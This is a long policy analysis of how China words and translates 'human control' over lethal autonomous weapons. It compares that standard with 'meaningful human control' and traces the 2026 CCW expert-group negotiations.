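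Translators have rendered 可控 as both "manageable" and "controllable", which can look like two different demands. China's 2022 paper calls for weapons that are "secure, reliable, manageable", where the CISS text has 安全、可靠、可控. That November, Xinhua (2022) reported in English that China wanted AI to be "safe, reliable, controllable", and the 2025 texts use "controllable" for 可控 throughout. The Chinese word had not changed, but someone who read only English might think China had tightened its position, because "manageable" can mean little more than "not too hard to cope with". CISS uses both translations in one glossary, with "manageable" where it copies the official English and "controllably" where it translates for itself.

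The glossary's definition of controllability raises a harder problem because it treats human control as an ability. In both languages, the entry gives "human control" as another name for the term. Under this definition, developers and users should build human judgement into a system's development, deployment and use, so that people can direct, supervise, evaluate, suspend or terminate what it does. If Chinese officials think the same way, "under human control" might require only that someone *could* control the weapon, and the sleeping operator would be acceptable.

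China's 2021 position paper suggests that "manageability" and human control are separate requirements. It asked countries to improve the "manageability" of AI technologies, then demanded human control of weapon systems in a separate sentence. But the English text of the 2022 paper suggests that the two overlap. It states that acceptable weapons "are always under human control", and continues "It means they can be used in a secure, credible, reliable and manageable manner". Human control seems to be a summary of the qualities that follow, which also include suspension and compliance with IHL.

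The CISS text joins the same ideas with 且 (qiě), "and". On that wording, acceptable weapons should be under human control and should also be controllable and open to suspension. The Chinese would then include more requirements than the English, but would leave human control undefined. The scholars may have condensed the sentence when they copied it, so confirming the wording requires the paper's own Chinese file.

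管控 (guǎnkòng) means "manage and control". In October and November 2025, China used the same Chinese clause to encourage countries to improve their 管控能力 over conventional weapons. The October translator wrote "capacity to manage and control", and the translator of China's November paper wrote "control capacities". Neither phrase refers to what an operator does during a strike.

### The two phrases China called vague

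"Meaningful human control", one of the two phrases that China rejected in 2016, has a direct Chinese equivalent, 有意义的人类控制. The Chinese phrase doesn't appear in any of the five bilingual texts from 2023 to 2026.

CISS does have an entry for the concept, but under 有目的的人类控制 (yǒu mùdì de rénlèi kòngzhì), or "purposeful human control". Purposeful control may not be meaningful, as when an operator approves fifty blurred images in a row in order to destroy armoured vehicles. The entry's definition is stricter than the word "purposeful" suggests. It describes control in which a human gives the last confirmation at key points, including target verification and the moment before a strike. The English edition omits the word "last", so it doesn't make clear that the human has the final say. Both editions note that scholars proposed the phrase and that it is not an official military term.

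English commentary can also blur the distinction. The Lieber Institute's analysis of March 2026 says China has held that these systems must stay under "Meaningful Human Control" and wants "appropriate" human involvement in the weapons it would permit. China's 2022 paper uses neither expression, referring instead to "human control" and "necessary human-machine interaction". The analysis may be paraphrasing what delegates said in the room, but a reader would think that China had adopted the adjective it complained about.

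"Human judgement" has a straightforward Chinese translation, 人类判断, which CISS scholars used in an earlier report and contrasted with 人类控制, "human control". 判断 is harder to translate by itself. The 2022 paper divides an attack into stages, which the CISS text gives as 观察、判断、决策、行动. The English is "observation, orientation, decision, action", the usual Western military terms. So 判断 corresponds to "judgement" in 人类判断 but to "orientation" in the list of stages.

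China argues in the same passage that a weapon with autonomous functions at certain stages doesn't necessarily cause indiscriminate effects. A Chinese reader can see that 判断 is one of those stages and that a machine might perform it, but the English translation uses "orientation", which gives readers no reason to connect it with the debate about judgement. Many English speakers think only people exercise judgement, so "human judgement" sounds almost redundant to them. The word "human" adds more meaning in Chinese military usage, where a machine might also perform 判断.

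### Intervention, involvement and interaction

The CISS translators used "intervention" for four different Chinese words. The operator of the road drone illustrates the differences between them:

- 参与 (cānyù) is taking part, and launching the drone would be enough.
- 介入 (jièrù) is stepping into something, as when the operator opens the video feed and takes over the search.
- 干预 (gānyù) is intervening to change what is happening, for instance by sending the drone to another road.
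- 中止 (zhōngzhǐ) is breaking off the operation.

The translation of 中止 ("halt") matters most. The Chinese glossary requires that people be able to 中止 an acceptable weapon at any time, while the English edition requires that the weapon "allow human intervention at any time". A drone that let its operator adjust the search area but not call off the attack might meet the English requirement even though it would fail the Chinese one.

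In China's explanation of autonomy, one of the five characteristics, the official English translates 介入 as "intervention", which suggests stepping in after the start. "Involvement" would also be a fair translation, but it would narrow the class of unacceptable weapons further, since even launching a weapon might count as involvement. *红十字国际委员会关于自主武器系统的立场*, the Chinese version of the ICRC's position, uses 干预 for "intervention" when it describes weapons that select targets and apply force without human intervention. The two nouns are close in meaning, and the larger difference is that China's definition covers the whole task, while the ICRC's covers only target selection and the use of force.

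The official 2022 English also drops the word "full" from this characteristic, which the CISS text calls 全自主性 (quán zìzhǔxìng), "full autonomy". Without it, the English paper looks inconsistent, because one paragraph treats autonomy as a characteristic of unacceptable weapons and another says acceptable weapons may have "a high degree of autonomy". Restoring "full" makes the two paragraphs consistent.

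人机交互 (rénjī jiāohù) translates easily as "human-machine interaction", but the term is associated with computing. CISS defines it as the exchange of information between users and a computer system, and mentions speech recognition and virtual reality. When China asks for "necessary human-machine interaction" over a weapon's whole life, it evidently means the broader idea in the UN talks, which covers design and testing as well as use. An engineer unfamiliar with those talks could reasonably read the Chinese term as a demand for a better interface.

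### Suspend and terminate

Judging by the CISS glossary, "terminate" and "suspend" in the 2022 English text translate two different Chinese words. An unacceptable weapon has no means of termination (终止) once it has started, while people can suspend (中止) an acceptable one at any time. 终止 means bringing something to an end, and 中止 means breaking it off partway, usually leaving open whether it will resume.

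English readers are therefore right to treat these as separate ideas. But the two Chinese words are pronounced the same, including the tones. In a written paper the characters show which word is meant, but an interpreter listening to a Chinese delegate has to guess from context. An English record of a speech is poor evidence of which word the delegate meant, unless a Chinese text accompanies it.

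The choice of translation affects which weapons China's two categories cover. People can terminate a drone that self-destructs on command, even if it cannot pause, so it lacks one of the characteristics of an unacceptable weapon. It is less clear whether self-destruction also counts as suspension, and what suspension would require in practice. The CISS translators add to the confusion by calling the third characteristic "irreversibility". The Chinese term refers to an operation that nobody can stop, whereas every lethal strike is irreversible, including one by a soldier with a rifle.

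### Responsibility, accountability and people at the root

责任 (zérèn) covers a duty to do something, responsibility for having done it and legal liability for the result. 问责 (wènzé) is narrower and means calling someone to account. CISS distinguishes the two, using 问责机制 for "accountability mechanisms" and 责任 for "responsibility". The defence ministry's translators, however, used "accountability" for 责任 in March 2026, when Jiang warned that unrestrained military AI would erode the 责任 constraints on war. The English word suggests investigations and punishment, while the Chinese may refer to the sense of duty that restrains soldiers before they act.

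China's phrase for human responsibility is 最终责任主体 (zuìzhōng zérèn zhǔtǐ), which official translators render as "final subject of responsibility". This is literal but rather unclear. 主体 here means the party that bears the responsibility, so "humans ultimately bear responsibility" would be clearer. Neither version specifies which humans are responsible, which is the main point of disagreement.

Two related phrases are easy to misread. In the late 2025 texts, China calls for stronger 国家责任 (guójiā zérèn), translated as "national responsibility". The surrounding sentences are about governments managing their weapons well, although Chinese lawyers also use the term for the rules on a state's liability for breaking international law. The other phrase, 慎重负责 (shènzhòng fùzé), "prudent and responsible", shares a character with 责任 but is only a call for careful conduct.

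以人为本 is a broader slogan. The foreign ministry translates it as "people-centered", and the defence ministry used "human-oriented" in 2023. "Human-oriented" could be mistaken for an engineering term about keeping an operator in the loop, which the Chinese doesn't imply. In the April 2025 submission, the slogan heads a paragraph that includes human control, responsibility, dignity and rights. In the November paper, it appears without any mention of human control, so the slogan by itself isn't a demand for human control.

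### Agreed UN texts and the question of intent

A national paper shows how Chinese officials phrase things, while an agreed UN text must have the same meaning in six languages. The CCW's English title refers to weapons with "indiscriminate effects", and its Chinese title uses 滥杀滥伤作用, literally "the effect of killing and wounding indiscriminately". Both versions are equally authentic, although "effects" in English could also include damage to buildings. China's delegation used the treaty's wording, 滥杀滥伤, in its October 2025 statement. The fourth characteristic in the 2022 paper is 滥杀性, which mentions only killing, though the paper's explanation of it also covers wounding.

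The terms for the human role may be more awkward, since the elements text requires both control and human judgement. The ICRC already pairs the two nouns in Chinese as 控制和判断, so they aren't very difficult to translate. But if UN translators use 人类判断 ("human judgement") for the elements text, Chinese officials will be dealing with a term that doesn't appear in any of China's five bilingual texts.

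The mismatches do not necessarily show a deliberate attempt to send different messages at home and abroad. In the November 2025 paper, for example, the Chinese text calls the CCW an important platform to 规范 (guīfàn), or regulate, military uses of technology related to LAWS, while the English refers only to "exploring and agreeing on possible recommendations". The translators evidently knew the word, since they used "regulating" for 规范 later in the same paper. They may have borrowed stock UN language for the first passage, or someone may have wanted a weaker English sentence.

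A deliberate policy would probably make the English consistently weaker or consistently stronger than the Chinese, but the English is weaker on regulation in November 2025 and stronger on human control in March 2026. In 2023, the word "absolute" made the demand look stricter than any diplomat's version. Translators working separately in different ministries would produce roughly this pattern. Qiao-Franco and Bode argue that Chinese actors in defence, diplomacy, science and the economy hold competing ideas of human control, which would make uneven wording more likely. They do infer intent behind China's narrow definition of LAWS, but that argument concerns policy, and the translations are not good evidence for it.

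## What "under human control" would require of a weapon

China came closest to defining "human control" in terms an engineer could test in its working paper of July 2022. It asked states to sort autonomous weapons into two classes, and to prohibit the unacceptable ones and regulate the acceptable ones. Human control is part of both definitions. An unacceptable weapon operates without human intervention and control "during the entire process of executing a task". An acceptable one is "always under human control", and people can suspend it "at any time". Many autonomous weapons fit neither definition, though China seems to have assumed that every one would belong to one class or the other.

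### Never and always

The opposite of "never under control" is "under control at some point", which is much weaker than "always under control". Suppose the drone over the road flies for 40 minutes, but its radio link works only for the first minute, so nobody can influence it for the other 39. The drone fits neither the description of an unacceptable weapon, which requires control to be absent during the entire process, nor that of an acceptable one, which requires the weapon to be always under control.

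The wording on stopping a weapon leaves a similar gap. Once an unacceptable weapon has started operating, "there is no way to terminate the operation", whereas people can suspend an acceptable one at any time. A weapon that its operator can stop during only part of its flight fits neither description, even if suspending and terminating mean the same thing.

The answer also depends on when a "task" begins, which China didn't specify. If it includes planning, every weapon's task involves a person, because somebody chose the mission. If it begins at launch, a drone that never had a link could lack human involvement throughout. If it begins when the sensors first pick up a possible target, a drone that lost its link earlier in the flight could too. Launch is probably the most sensible starting point, since if planning counted, no weapon would fall in the unacceptable class.

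"Always" is difficult for a different reason. In the same paper, China said the main purpose of autonomy is to reduce a weapon's dependence on "human and external resources" and help it survive on the battlefield. Armies want autonomy partly because radio links fail. A strict reading of "always" would rule out autonomy when a link failed, which is when an army would need it. Either China accepts that loss, or it counts limits that people set before launch as a form of control. The second, looser reading has some support in the paper, because China asked countries to take account of "the confrontation on the modern battlefields" and to decide on their own measures.

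The suspension clause is harder to interpret loosely. An army can set the area, target profile and time limit before launch and call that control, but it cannot decide before launch to suspend an attack because of something that happens during it. Read literally, the clause is the paper's most demanding requirement, because the army would need a working means of stopping the weapon throughout its flight.

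No weapon could stay under human control until the last instant, because an order takes time to reach a drone and nobody can call back a warhead a tenth of a second before it hits. An engineer would need to know how close to impact a person must still be able to stop the weapon, and whether a two-second delay in the link is acceptable, but China gave no figure.

### How many of the five characteristics

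Lack of control is only one of the five characteristics China listed for unacceptable weapons, and designers could easily avoid some of the others.

- *Lethality* means enough lethal payload, and the means to deliver it. Almost any armed system has this.
- *Autonomy* is the absence of human intervention and control for the whole task.
- *Impossibility of termination* means that nobody can end the operation once it has started, so a reliable self-destruct command is enough to avoid it.
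- *Indiscriminate killing* means that the device kills and maims "regardless of conditions, scenarios and targets". A weapon that attacks only objects matching a profile is at least following a condition, however crude the profile.
- *Evolution* means that the device learns from its environment and expands its functions beyond human expectations. This depends on what people expected. A developer who predicted that the weapon would change in use could argue that nothing it learned was a surprise.

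China acknowledged that autonomy and evolution needed "more specific evaluation criteria", but it did not propose any.

It's also unclear how many of the five features a weapon must have to count as unacceptable. China introduced the list with the words "include but not limited to", which leave it open, but in the next paragraph it suggested a legal ban on weapons with "all of the five". The open list could mean that other features might also make a weapon unacceptable, which would widen the class, or it could equally mean that an unacceptable weapon must have these five features and perhaps some more, which would narrow it.

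The paragraph about the ban establishes only that having all five features is enough for a weapon to be banned, which leaves open whether a weapon with four is acceptable. China wrote that weapons with all five "clearly" carry significant humanitarian risks, so it may have been describing the plainest case and leaving the others for later. A government that wanted a wider ban could fairly quote China's phrase "not limited to" in support.

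But the stricter reading, that a weapon must have all five characteristics, is more natural. China proposed banning only weapons with that combination. Some of the characteristics also could not be enough on their own. A ban based on lethality alone would cover every armed weapon, and one based on impossibility of termination alone would cover artillery shells.

This reading leaves most combinations of characteristics unclassified. China wanted the talks to focus on weapons with a lethal payload, so lethality can be assumed. Each of the other four characteristics can be present or absent, which makes sixteen combinations. Only one is unacceptable. An acceptable weapon has to be under control, open to suspension and compliant with IHL, so it can't have autonomy, impossibility of termination or indiscriminate killing. That leaves at most two acceptable combinations, one with evolution and one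 without. The remaining thirteen belong to neither class. Some of these would rarely occur in practice, but others describe weapons an army might well want.

### Five weapons

The five invented weapons below show where the gap matters. Each carries a lethal payload, attacks only a certain kind of target and doesn't learn in use, so none has all five characteristics. The open question is whether each meets the conditions for an acceptable weapon. A loitering munition is a drone that circles until it finds something to attack.

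| Weapon | Is control absent throughout? | Is it always under control? | Can people suspend it at any time? | Class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ship's defensive gun on automatic, with a crew at the off switch | No | Yes, if the power to switch it off counts | Yes, though not the shells already in the air | Probably acceptable |
| Loitering munition with a live abort link | No | Yes, if somebody is watching | Yes, until the last moments | Acceptable |
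| The same munition once the enemy jams the link | No, because the link worked earlier | Only if limits set before launch count | No | Neither |
| Swarm whose supervisor has 10 seconds to veto 40 strikes | No | Yes, in form | Yes, in form | Acceptable on the wording |
| Homing missile with no abort | Yes, if the task begins at launch | Only if choosing the target counts | No | Neither, unless it isn't an autonomous weapon at all |

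The ship's gun is the best example for China's view that autonomy can be harmless. Missiles may arrive too fast for the crew to approve each burst, and on the open sea there may be nobody else nearby. The crew can switch the gun off, and it seems reasonable to treat the gun as the weapon system and the shells as already expended. A loitering munition doesn't allow that distinction, because the same device searches for the target and explodes.

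Enemy jamming moves the loitering munition out of the acceptable class in mid-flight, so a government that examines the munition before buying it can't know which class it will be in during a battle. Designers could program it to break off whenever it loses contact. China's clause requires that "human beings" be able to suspend the weapon. Here the machine would stop itself, but people would have chosen that response beforehand, which would serve the clause's purpose fairly well. However, an enemy with a cheap jammer could then defeat every munition the army launched, so commanders have a strong reason to prefer one that carries on without contact.

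In the swarm, the supervisor has a quarter of a second for each strike. That is about how long a person takes to press a button when a light comes on, so he has no time to look at a picture. If he spends five seconds on one doubtful target, he has five seconds left for the other 39, or about an eighth of a second each. A button that halts all forty strikes at once would easily satisfy the suspension clause. But he would have to stop every lawful strike to prevent one unlawful one, and he would have almost no information to base that decision on.

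So a nominal veto can satisfy China's wording without giving anyone real control. The clause requires that people be able to stop the weapon, but not that they have the time or information they need to decide whether to stop it. China did add that those who use such weapons must receive "comprehensive and systematic training", but training wouldn't give them more than ten seconds to decide. The requirement to comply with IHL might still rule out the swarm if forty strikes in ten seconds left no chance to take feasible precautions, but the promise of human control would add nothing to that restriction.

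Other participants in the Geneva talks raised this problem in 2026. Sri Lanka argued in March, according to a United Nations machine transcript, that a weapon which identifies targets extremely quickly could undermine people's ability to intervene meaningfully later in the attack. INHR, an organisation that holds expert dialogues among countries with military AI, told the group in August that human control depends partly on whether a person can understand and direct the system. It warned, according to a United Nations transcript, that a weapon may remain "nominally under human control" while pursuing objectives in ways its commander never intended. Advocates of "meaningful human control" share this concern.

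For the homing missile, by contrast, the wording seems too strict. An operator picks out an enemy ship and fires, and the missile follows that ship until it hits. Nobody can recall it, so it fails the suspension clause. Yet armies have used such missiles for decades, and China presumably considers them acceptable. The obvious solution is to say that a homing missile isn't an autonomous weapon, in which case neither class applies to it. In 2022 China asked the expert group to distinguish remote-controlled, automatic and autonomous weapons, which would allow this solution, but it didn't explain where the boundaries lie.

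### Is the threshold too narrow?

In a March 2026 analysis for the Lieber Institute, Gerald Mako, a research affiliate at Cambridge University's Central Asia Forum, called China's proposed prohibition "remarkably narrow" because it covers only weapons with all five characteristics. He wrote that this leaves out a wide range of autonomous capabilities, many of which China is developing. Some of those weapons could still fail to comply with international humanitarian law, for example by failing to tell civilians from combatants in cluttered surroundings. He thought China's approach came closer to having people supervise a weapon than to having them approve each strike.

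The sixteen combinations support Mako's point about the ban. His suggestion that the remaining weapons could count as compliant under China's framing is less convincing. One that can't tell civilians from combatants would fail China's conditions for an acceptable weapon, which include distinction, proportionality and precaution, so it would be neither banned nor acceptable. Mako's point about verification is stronger. China would let each country decide on its own measures, and he notes that China, like other major powers, reveals very little about how it examines new weapons. An outsider would have trouble finding out whether anyone had applied the conditions at all.

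Chinese officials have two answers to the criticism that their position is too narrow. Delegates say weapons with no human oversight could arrive soon, and the 2022 paper argues that "general prohibitions or restrictions" might weaken countries' legitimate defences and even their right to use the technology peacefully.

The delegates' answer addresses only autonomy. It doesn't explain why states should ban a weapon without oversight only if it also can't be terminated, kills indiscriminately and evolves. An army would have little use for a weapon that kills regardless of target, since it might kill the army's own troops. That requirement is probably the main reason the class seems to contain no weapons.

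The argument about defence is stronger. A rule that required a person to approve every shot would leave the ship's crew exposed, and a government is entitled to object to that. The objection supports treating the gun differently from a drone over a town, but not confining the ban to weapons with all five characteristics. China partly accepted this when it called for "tiered and categorized regulation" of acceptable weapons. It didn't describe the tiers, so it is unclear whether the jammed munition would face stricter rules than the gun.

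Research on how China's position developed may help explain why it has left so much open. In a 2023 study in *The Chinese Journal of International Politics*, Qiao-Franco and Bode combined research on international norms with practice theory, which looks for the origins of norms in what people routinely do as well as in what governments formally agree. They traced the competing Chinese ideas of human control to the everyday practices of the people who hold them. The resulting view of human-machine interaction contains "many shades of grey". In their account, the narrow idea of LAWS serves to separate those weapons from the uses of AI that China considers "beneficial".

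A small prohibited class and a general promise of control over everything else would fit that finding well. Diplomats could support a ban while engineers and officers kept nearly all their programmes. But this explanation covers how the policy formed, not how a Chinese officer would apply the word "always" when a radio link fails. The study also came out three years before the expert group settled its own description of LAWS, and in that debate Chinese delegates had to be more specific about what they count as human intervention.

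### The 2026 argument over what counts as a LAWS

The expert group began its March 2026 session with the paragraph that characterises LAWS. The draft under discussion, *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text status 18 December 2025* (CCW GGE on LAWS, 2025), concerned human intervention only while the weapon identifies, selects and engages its target, a shorter period than China's "entire process of executing a task". An operator could steer a drone for half an hour and then let it find and attack a target by itself. The drone would meet the draft's description even though a human had controlled it for part of the task.

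A clarifying sentence followed, stating that a weapon is not excluded merely because a human operator "sets the parameters of the target(s)". It was meant to close the loophole that came with the verb "identify". Varella (2025) reports in *Make It or Break It* that delegations had discussed ICRC wording on these functions on the last day of their September 2025 session. In March, Switzerland thanked the ICRC for the proposal behind the new sentence.

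According to the United Nations transcript of 2 March, China's delegate supported listing all three functions but objected to the sentence. She called it vague and asked whether an operator intervenes by setting the parameters. If so, she said, the weapon should not count as a LAWS, and the sentence would contradict the paragraph it was meant to clarify. She asked the group to discuss the sentence further or delete it.

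India had offered a way to answer this question earlier that morning. If setting the parameters amounts to fixing the target, the characterisation shouldn't cover the weapon, because the weapon only has to work out how to follow that target. The characterisation should apply if the parameters are only conditions and the weapon determines whether an object it finds meets them. This test excludes the homing missile and includes the loitering munition, which seems right. Canada went further and argued that setting parameters does not by itself involve people enough for them to exercise the judgement that proportionality and precautions require.

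China's question also matters for the 2022 paper. If choosing a target profile counts as human intervention and is part of the task, hardly any weapon could have the characteristic of autonomy, because somebody always supplies a profile or trains the software that contains one. But the delegate only asked the question, and the transcript comes from speech-recognition software, so it would be unwise to treat her words as a considered position.

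By August, the sentence covered a human being who designs, programs "or otherwise determines a set of potential targets or characteristics thereof". According to the United Nations transcript of 31 August, China asked the group to delete it. Its delegate argued that the wording might include weapons that involve human intervention, such as missiles. He also repeated a point from March, that the talks should exclude long-standing conventional weapons that international law already regulates.

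The next sentence in the draft already dealt with much of the reasonable worry about missiles, because it excluded any weapon for which the people carrying out the attack determine the specific target or group of targets. A homing missile fired at a chosen ship would be outside the characterisation even if the group deleted the sentence that China disliked. Deletion would have made more difference to the loitering munition. Pakistan described a munition sent against a category of objects, over a wide area and for a long period, as the "paradigm case" of what the group was discussing. Without the sentence, the owner of such a munition could say that a person had intervened by choosing the category.

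Brazil thought that even the sentence excluding weapons with chosen targets went too far. A munition that an operator directs at a specific target might search for it for hours or days while the circumstances around the target changed. Brazil contrasted this with existing fire-and-forget weapons, which operate for a relatively short time. It proposed that operators should also have to determine the time and circumstances of the engagement. Adding time to the test would help with the jammed munition, because a long flight without contact is riskier than a short one. China's 2022 paper has no time limit.

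In March the United States told the group that LAWS include systems that states have used for decades without legal controversy, and it mentioned close-in weapon systems, which include the ship's gun. China has not said whether it regards such guns as LAWS, but its remarks about long-existing conventional weapons suggest that it would rather leave them out.

China also wanted lethality written into the characterisation. In March it called lethality an "intrinsic property" of LAWS and asked the chair to restore his May 2025 wording. In August it agreed with Russia that the mandate required a reference to lethality, and proposed adding that LAWS are weapons "designed to be used to kill people" and able to do so.

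This test is narrower than the one in the 2022 paper, where lethality meant having a sufficient lethal payload. An anti-tank munition has such a payload and may well kill the crew, but its manufacturer could still say it designed the munition to destroy vehicles. In 2022, China had wanted the group to distinguish weapons against equipment from weapons against people, but it was then asking for clearer concepts. Making the purpose of killing people part of the characterisation could have put many anti-vehicle weapons outside any rules the group later wrote.

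China did not succeed on either point. In den Bosch replied in August that removing parts of the paragraph would "tear apart the text", and he was hesitant about wording based on design. On 4 September, according to a United Nations transcript, he stated for the record that the group had considered proposals based on a weapon's purpose and had not adopted them. Under the understanding he read out that day, the loitering munition is a LAWS even if its operator sent it to look for tanks.

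China still welcomed the report's adoption at the Preparatory Committee the following week, as another United Nations transcript shows. It may have given up little by accepting the paragraph. AFP's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) described the text as "defining" LAWS, but in den Bosch called the paragraph a working characterisation. As Pakistan pointed out in August, it doesn't prohibit or permit anything by itself. China's complaint that broad limits could harm legitimate defence therefore applies less to this paragraph than to the rules that might follow from it.

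The paragraph also ends with a clause that allows states to include or exclude certain types of weapon later. China called an earlier version of the clause helpful in March, and could use the clause to ask again to exclude missiles and other established weapons once states start work on an instrument.

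## Comparison with "meaningful human control"

The phrase "meaningful human control" began as a reply to the British government. In early 2013, ministers said that the operation of British weapon systems would always be under human control. In April, the British disarmament organisation Article 36 responded with a short paper, *Killer Robots: UK Government Policy on Fully Autonomous Weapons*. It welcomed the promise but objected that ministers had not explained what counted as human control, and it asked for meaningful human control over individual attacks. China's 2022 promise is nearly the same as the British one, so the question of what counts as human control applies to China too.

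### Three accounts of the phrase

Heather Roff and Richard Moyes gave the reasoning behind "meaningful human control" in a 2016 briefing paper for Article 36, *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Weapons*. They started from the premises that a machine applying force without any human control is unacceptable, and that a person who presses a fire button because a computer prompts him to, without understanding the situation, isn't really in control either. China's wording covers only the first premise.

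They then named four components, which the drone over the road can illustrate.

- The technology has to be predictable, reliable and transparent. If the drone sometimes dives at combine harvesters and its makers can't explain why, no amount of care at launch will make up for that.
- The user needs accurate information about the aim, the technology and the place. The operator should know, for example, that Tuesday is market day.
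- A person has to judge and act in time, and be able to intervene in time. A look at the road at nine o'clock is little help with a strike at noon.
- Somebody has to be accountable for the result.

The ICRC reaches a similar conclusion from the law of armed conflict, without relying on the word "meaningful". Its 2021 position recommended limits on the types of target, the duration and area of a weapon's operation, the scale of its use, and the situations in which armies use it. It also recommended that people supervise the weapon and be able to intervene. Each limit reduces how much can change between launch and strike. For example, an army could send the drone only against tanks, for ten minutes instead of forty, along two kilometres of desert track, with an operator who can call it off.

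According to a United Nations transcript, the ICRC told the expert group on 1 September 2026 that the law requires people to control a weapon's effects "in the circumstances of a specific attack", meaning they must be able to anticipate, direct and limit those effects. It said the law does not necessarily require direct control over the weapon itself.

The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven offered a more abstract account in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018). Their account has two conditions, adapted from John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's theory of moral responsibility, which holds that a person controls an action if it comes from a process that responds to reasons and is the person's own.

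The first condition, *tracking*, requires the system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the relevant facts in its environment. Suppose a drone is attacking an armoured vehicle when the crew climbs out with raised hands. The commander would want the drone to break off, because nobody may attack soldiers who are surrendering. If neither the drone nor anyone supervising it can react to the raised hands, the system does not meet the condition.

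The second, *tracing*, requires at least one person in the chain of design and use who understands what the system can do and recognises their own responsibility for it. Suppose the target profile also matches road rollers, but the commander doesn't know this, and the engineers didn't know the army would fly the drone near building sites. If the drone hits a road roller, nobody in the chain had the understanding that tracing requires.

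The three accounts largely overlap but sometimes disagree. A drone that recognised surrender and broke off its attack by itself might satisfy tracking and tracing even if nobody could recall it. It would still fail Article 36's test, which requires a person who can intervene.

### Five points of comparison

| Question | China's "human control" | Article 36 | ICRC | Tracking and tracing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
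| What do people control? | Weapon systems | Individual attacks | The weapon's effects in a specific attack | People and machines as one system |
| When? | "Always" | In time to affect the attack | Before use, through limits, and during it, through supervision | Throughout design and use |
| What must they know? | Nothing stated, though users need training | The aim, the technology and the surroundings | Enough to anticipate the effects | What the system can do, and their own responsibility |
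| Must they be able to intervene? | Yes, by suspending the weapon "at any time" | Yes, in time | Yes, in time | Not necessarily |
| What if control is missing? | A ban, if the weapon has the other four characteristics | The use of force is unacceptable | A ban on the worst systems and limits on the rest | Nobody can properly answer for the outcome |

The first row matters because an army can control a weapon system well and still carry out a particular attack badly. An army might lock up its drones, test the software and let only senior officers order a launch, so that no drone ever does anything its commanders have not authorised. If one of those officers then sends a drone over the road without checking who is on it, the army has the system under control, but under Article 36's account nobody has meaningful control over that attack. China would not have to call the attack lawful, because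 its 2022 paper also requires acceptable weapons to comply with IHL, which applies to each attack. But the strike would then be unlawful under IHL, and the requirement of human control would add nothing.

On timing, China's "always" sounds stricter than anything advocates of meaningful human control ask for. Article 36 wanted people to judge and act in time to affect the outcome, which allows for periods when nobody is doing either.

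The two standards differ most in what they require the operator to know. China's 2022 paper requires the people who use a weapon to have training, but not to know anything about the particular target, the civilians nearby or why the software chose one object over another. The supervisor with ten seconds to veto forty strikes could therefore satisfy China's wording. He would fail Article 36's test, and he would also fail the ICRC's if he couldn't anticipate what the strikes would do. Article 36 chose the word "meaningful" so that somebody would have to ask what the operator knows, although the word alone can't ensure that he knows enough.

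On intervention, by contrast, China's paper requires more than Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven do and at least as much as Article 36 does. A government that took the suspension clause literally would have to give up some weapons that the two philosophers might accept.

The positions also differ on the consequences of a lack of control. For campaigners, a lack of meaningful control alone makes an attack unacceptable. The ICRC described to the expert group a "layered response" in which states should rule out the systems that are hardest to control and restrict all the others. China's approach also has two tiers, but on the more natural reading of its 2022 paper, a complete absence of control leads to a ban only if the system also has the other four characteristics.

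### Does China endorse the phrase?

Mako's article for the Lieber Institute attributes the phrase "meaningful human control" to China, even in a heading, "China's Rhetoric of Meaningful Human Control". This misstates China's wording, and the mistake matters because it would put China among the states that have campaigned for that standard.

He quotes no Chinese text that contains the phrase. He cites China's repeated statement that weapons must remain "always under human control" and treats the two expressions as equivalent. They differ under his own definition of meaningful control, which requires people to keep sufficient oversight, judgement and accountability over the choice and engagement of targets. China's formula doesn't mention the choice of targets or define how much oversight is sufficient.

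No Chinese text supports him. *The position paper submitted by the Chinese delegation* (2016) mentions meaningful human control only to call it vague. Later Chinese papers and speeches omit the word "meaningful", as did China's delegate when the expert group spent a day on the subject in September 2026. A Chinese diplomat may have used the full phrase approvingly at one of the many sessions since 2014, but an isolated remark would hardly outweigh ten years of papers.

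Many people in the talks use "meaningful human control" as a name for the whole subject, so the confusion is understandable. Stop Killer Robots, the campaign coalition, told the group that this was its term for the overall concept "whatever formulation states settle on", according to a United Nations transcript. Mako also correctly predicted modest concessions on terminology "around human judgment", and China made one about five months later.

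### How the 2026 clause took shape

By then "meaningful human control" no longer appeared in the main draft. Sweden said on 1 September that the phrase had enjoyed broad support for many years, and that its replacement, "context-appropriate human judgement and control", was already a compromise. Belgium and Peru also said that meaningful human control had been their starting position and that they had compromised.

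The successor was not much clearer. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3* reproduces questions that the chair, in den Bosch, put to delegations in 2025. He asked whether people always had to exercise judgement and control while a weapon selected and engaged its target, or whether in some situations they could do so indirectly, before the weapon began selecting. The drone without a link raises the same question, which the group had not answered after more than a decade of talks.

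Acheson reported that, in the draft delegations discussed in January 2026, in den Bosch had moved the phrase from the part on existing IHL to the part on obligations specific to LAWS. The move gave states that saw human control as a way of obeying existing law more reason to fear that the text would create a new rule.

The 5 June 2026 version, which went into the draft final report in July, dropped "context-appropriate". Its paragraph 36 stated that "human judgement and control" were needed to uphold compliance with international law, and added that this did not imply constant direct human control. On 11 August, in den Bosch circulated suggestions that reversed the order to "control and human judgement". They also replaced the sentence about constant control with a longer one, under which humans exercise control directly or indirectly, "provided they determine" from the attack's anticipated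 effects that the use will comply with IHL.

He explained on 1 September that several delegations found "human" ambiguous when it came directly before "control". Israel, for instance, thought the older phrase suggested that people would supervise a weapon throughout its operation. The new word order avoided this by leaving "control" without an adjective, but other governments disliked that omission. Pakistan warned that readers might conclude a machine could control itself. Bonnie Docherty asked states to attach "human" to both nouns in Human Rights Watch's statement from the same day, *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts* (2026).

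The longer sentence caused more trouble than the word order. According to a United Nations transcript, Pakistan pointed out that a proviso can become a substitute for the requirement it qualifies. A state could satisfy the whole paragraph by deciding in good faith before launch that an attack would be lawful, regardless of how much power it had to restrain the weapon afterwards. Ireland made the related point that a judgement made before launch is worth less the longer the weapon operates by itself.

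Ireland proposed that people must keep the judgement needed to determine that the effects will comply with IHL, and must "retain the capacity to give effect to that judgment throughout the operation". Singapore objected that an air defence system may have only seconds to respond, too little time for a person to intervene meaningfully. Finland said that every weapon has a point of no return. Both feared that "throughout" would reintroduce a requirement for constant control. Norway replied that the wording meant only that if the law requires a person to make a judgement at a certain moment, that person must be able to apply the result to the weapon at that moment.

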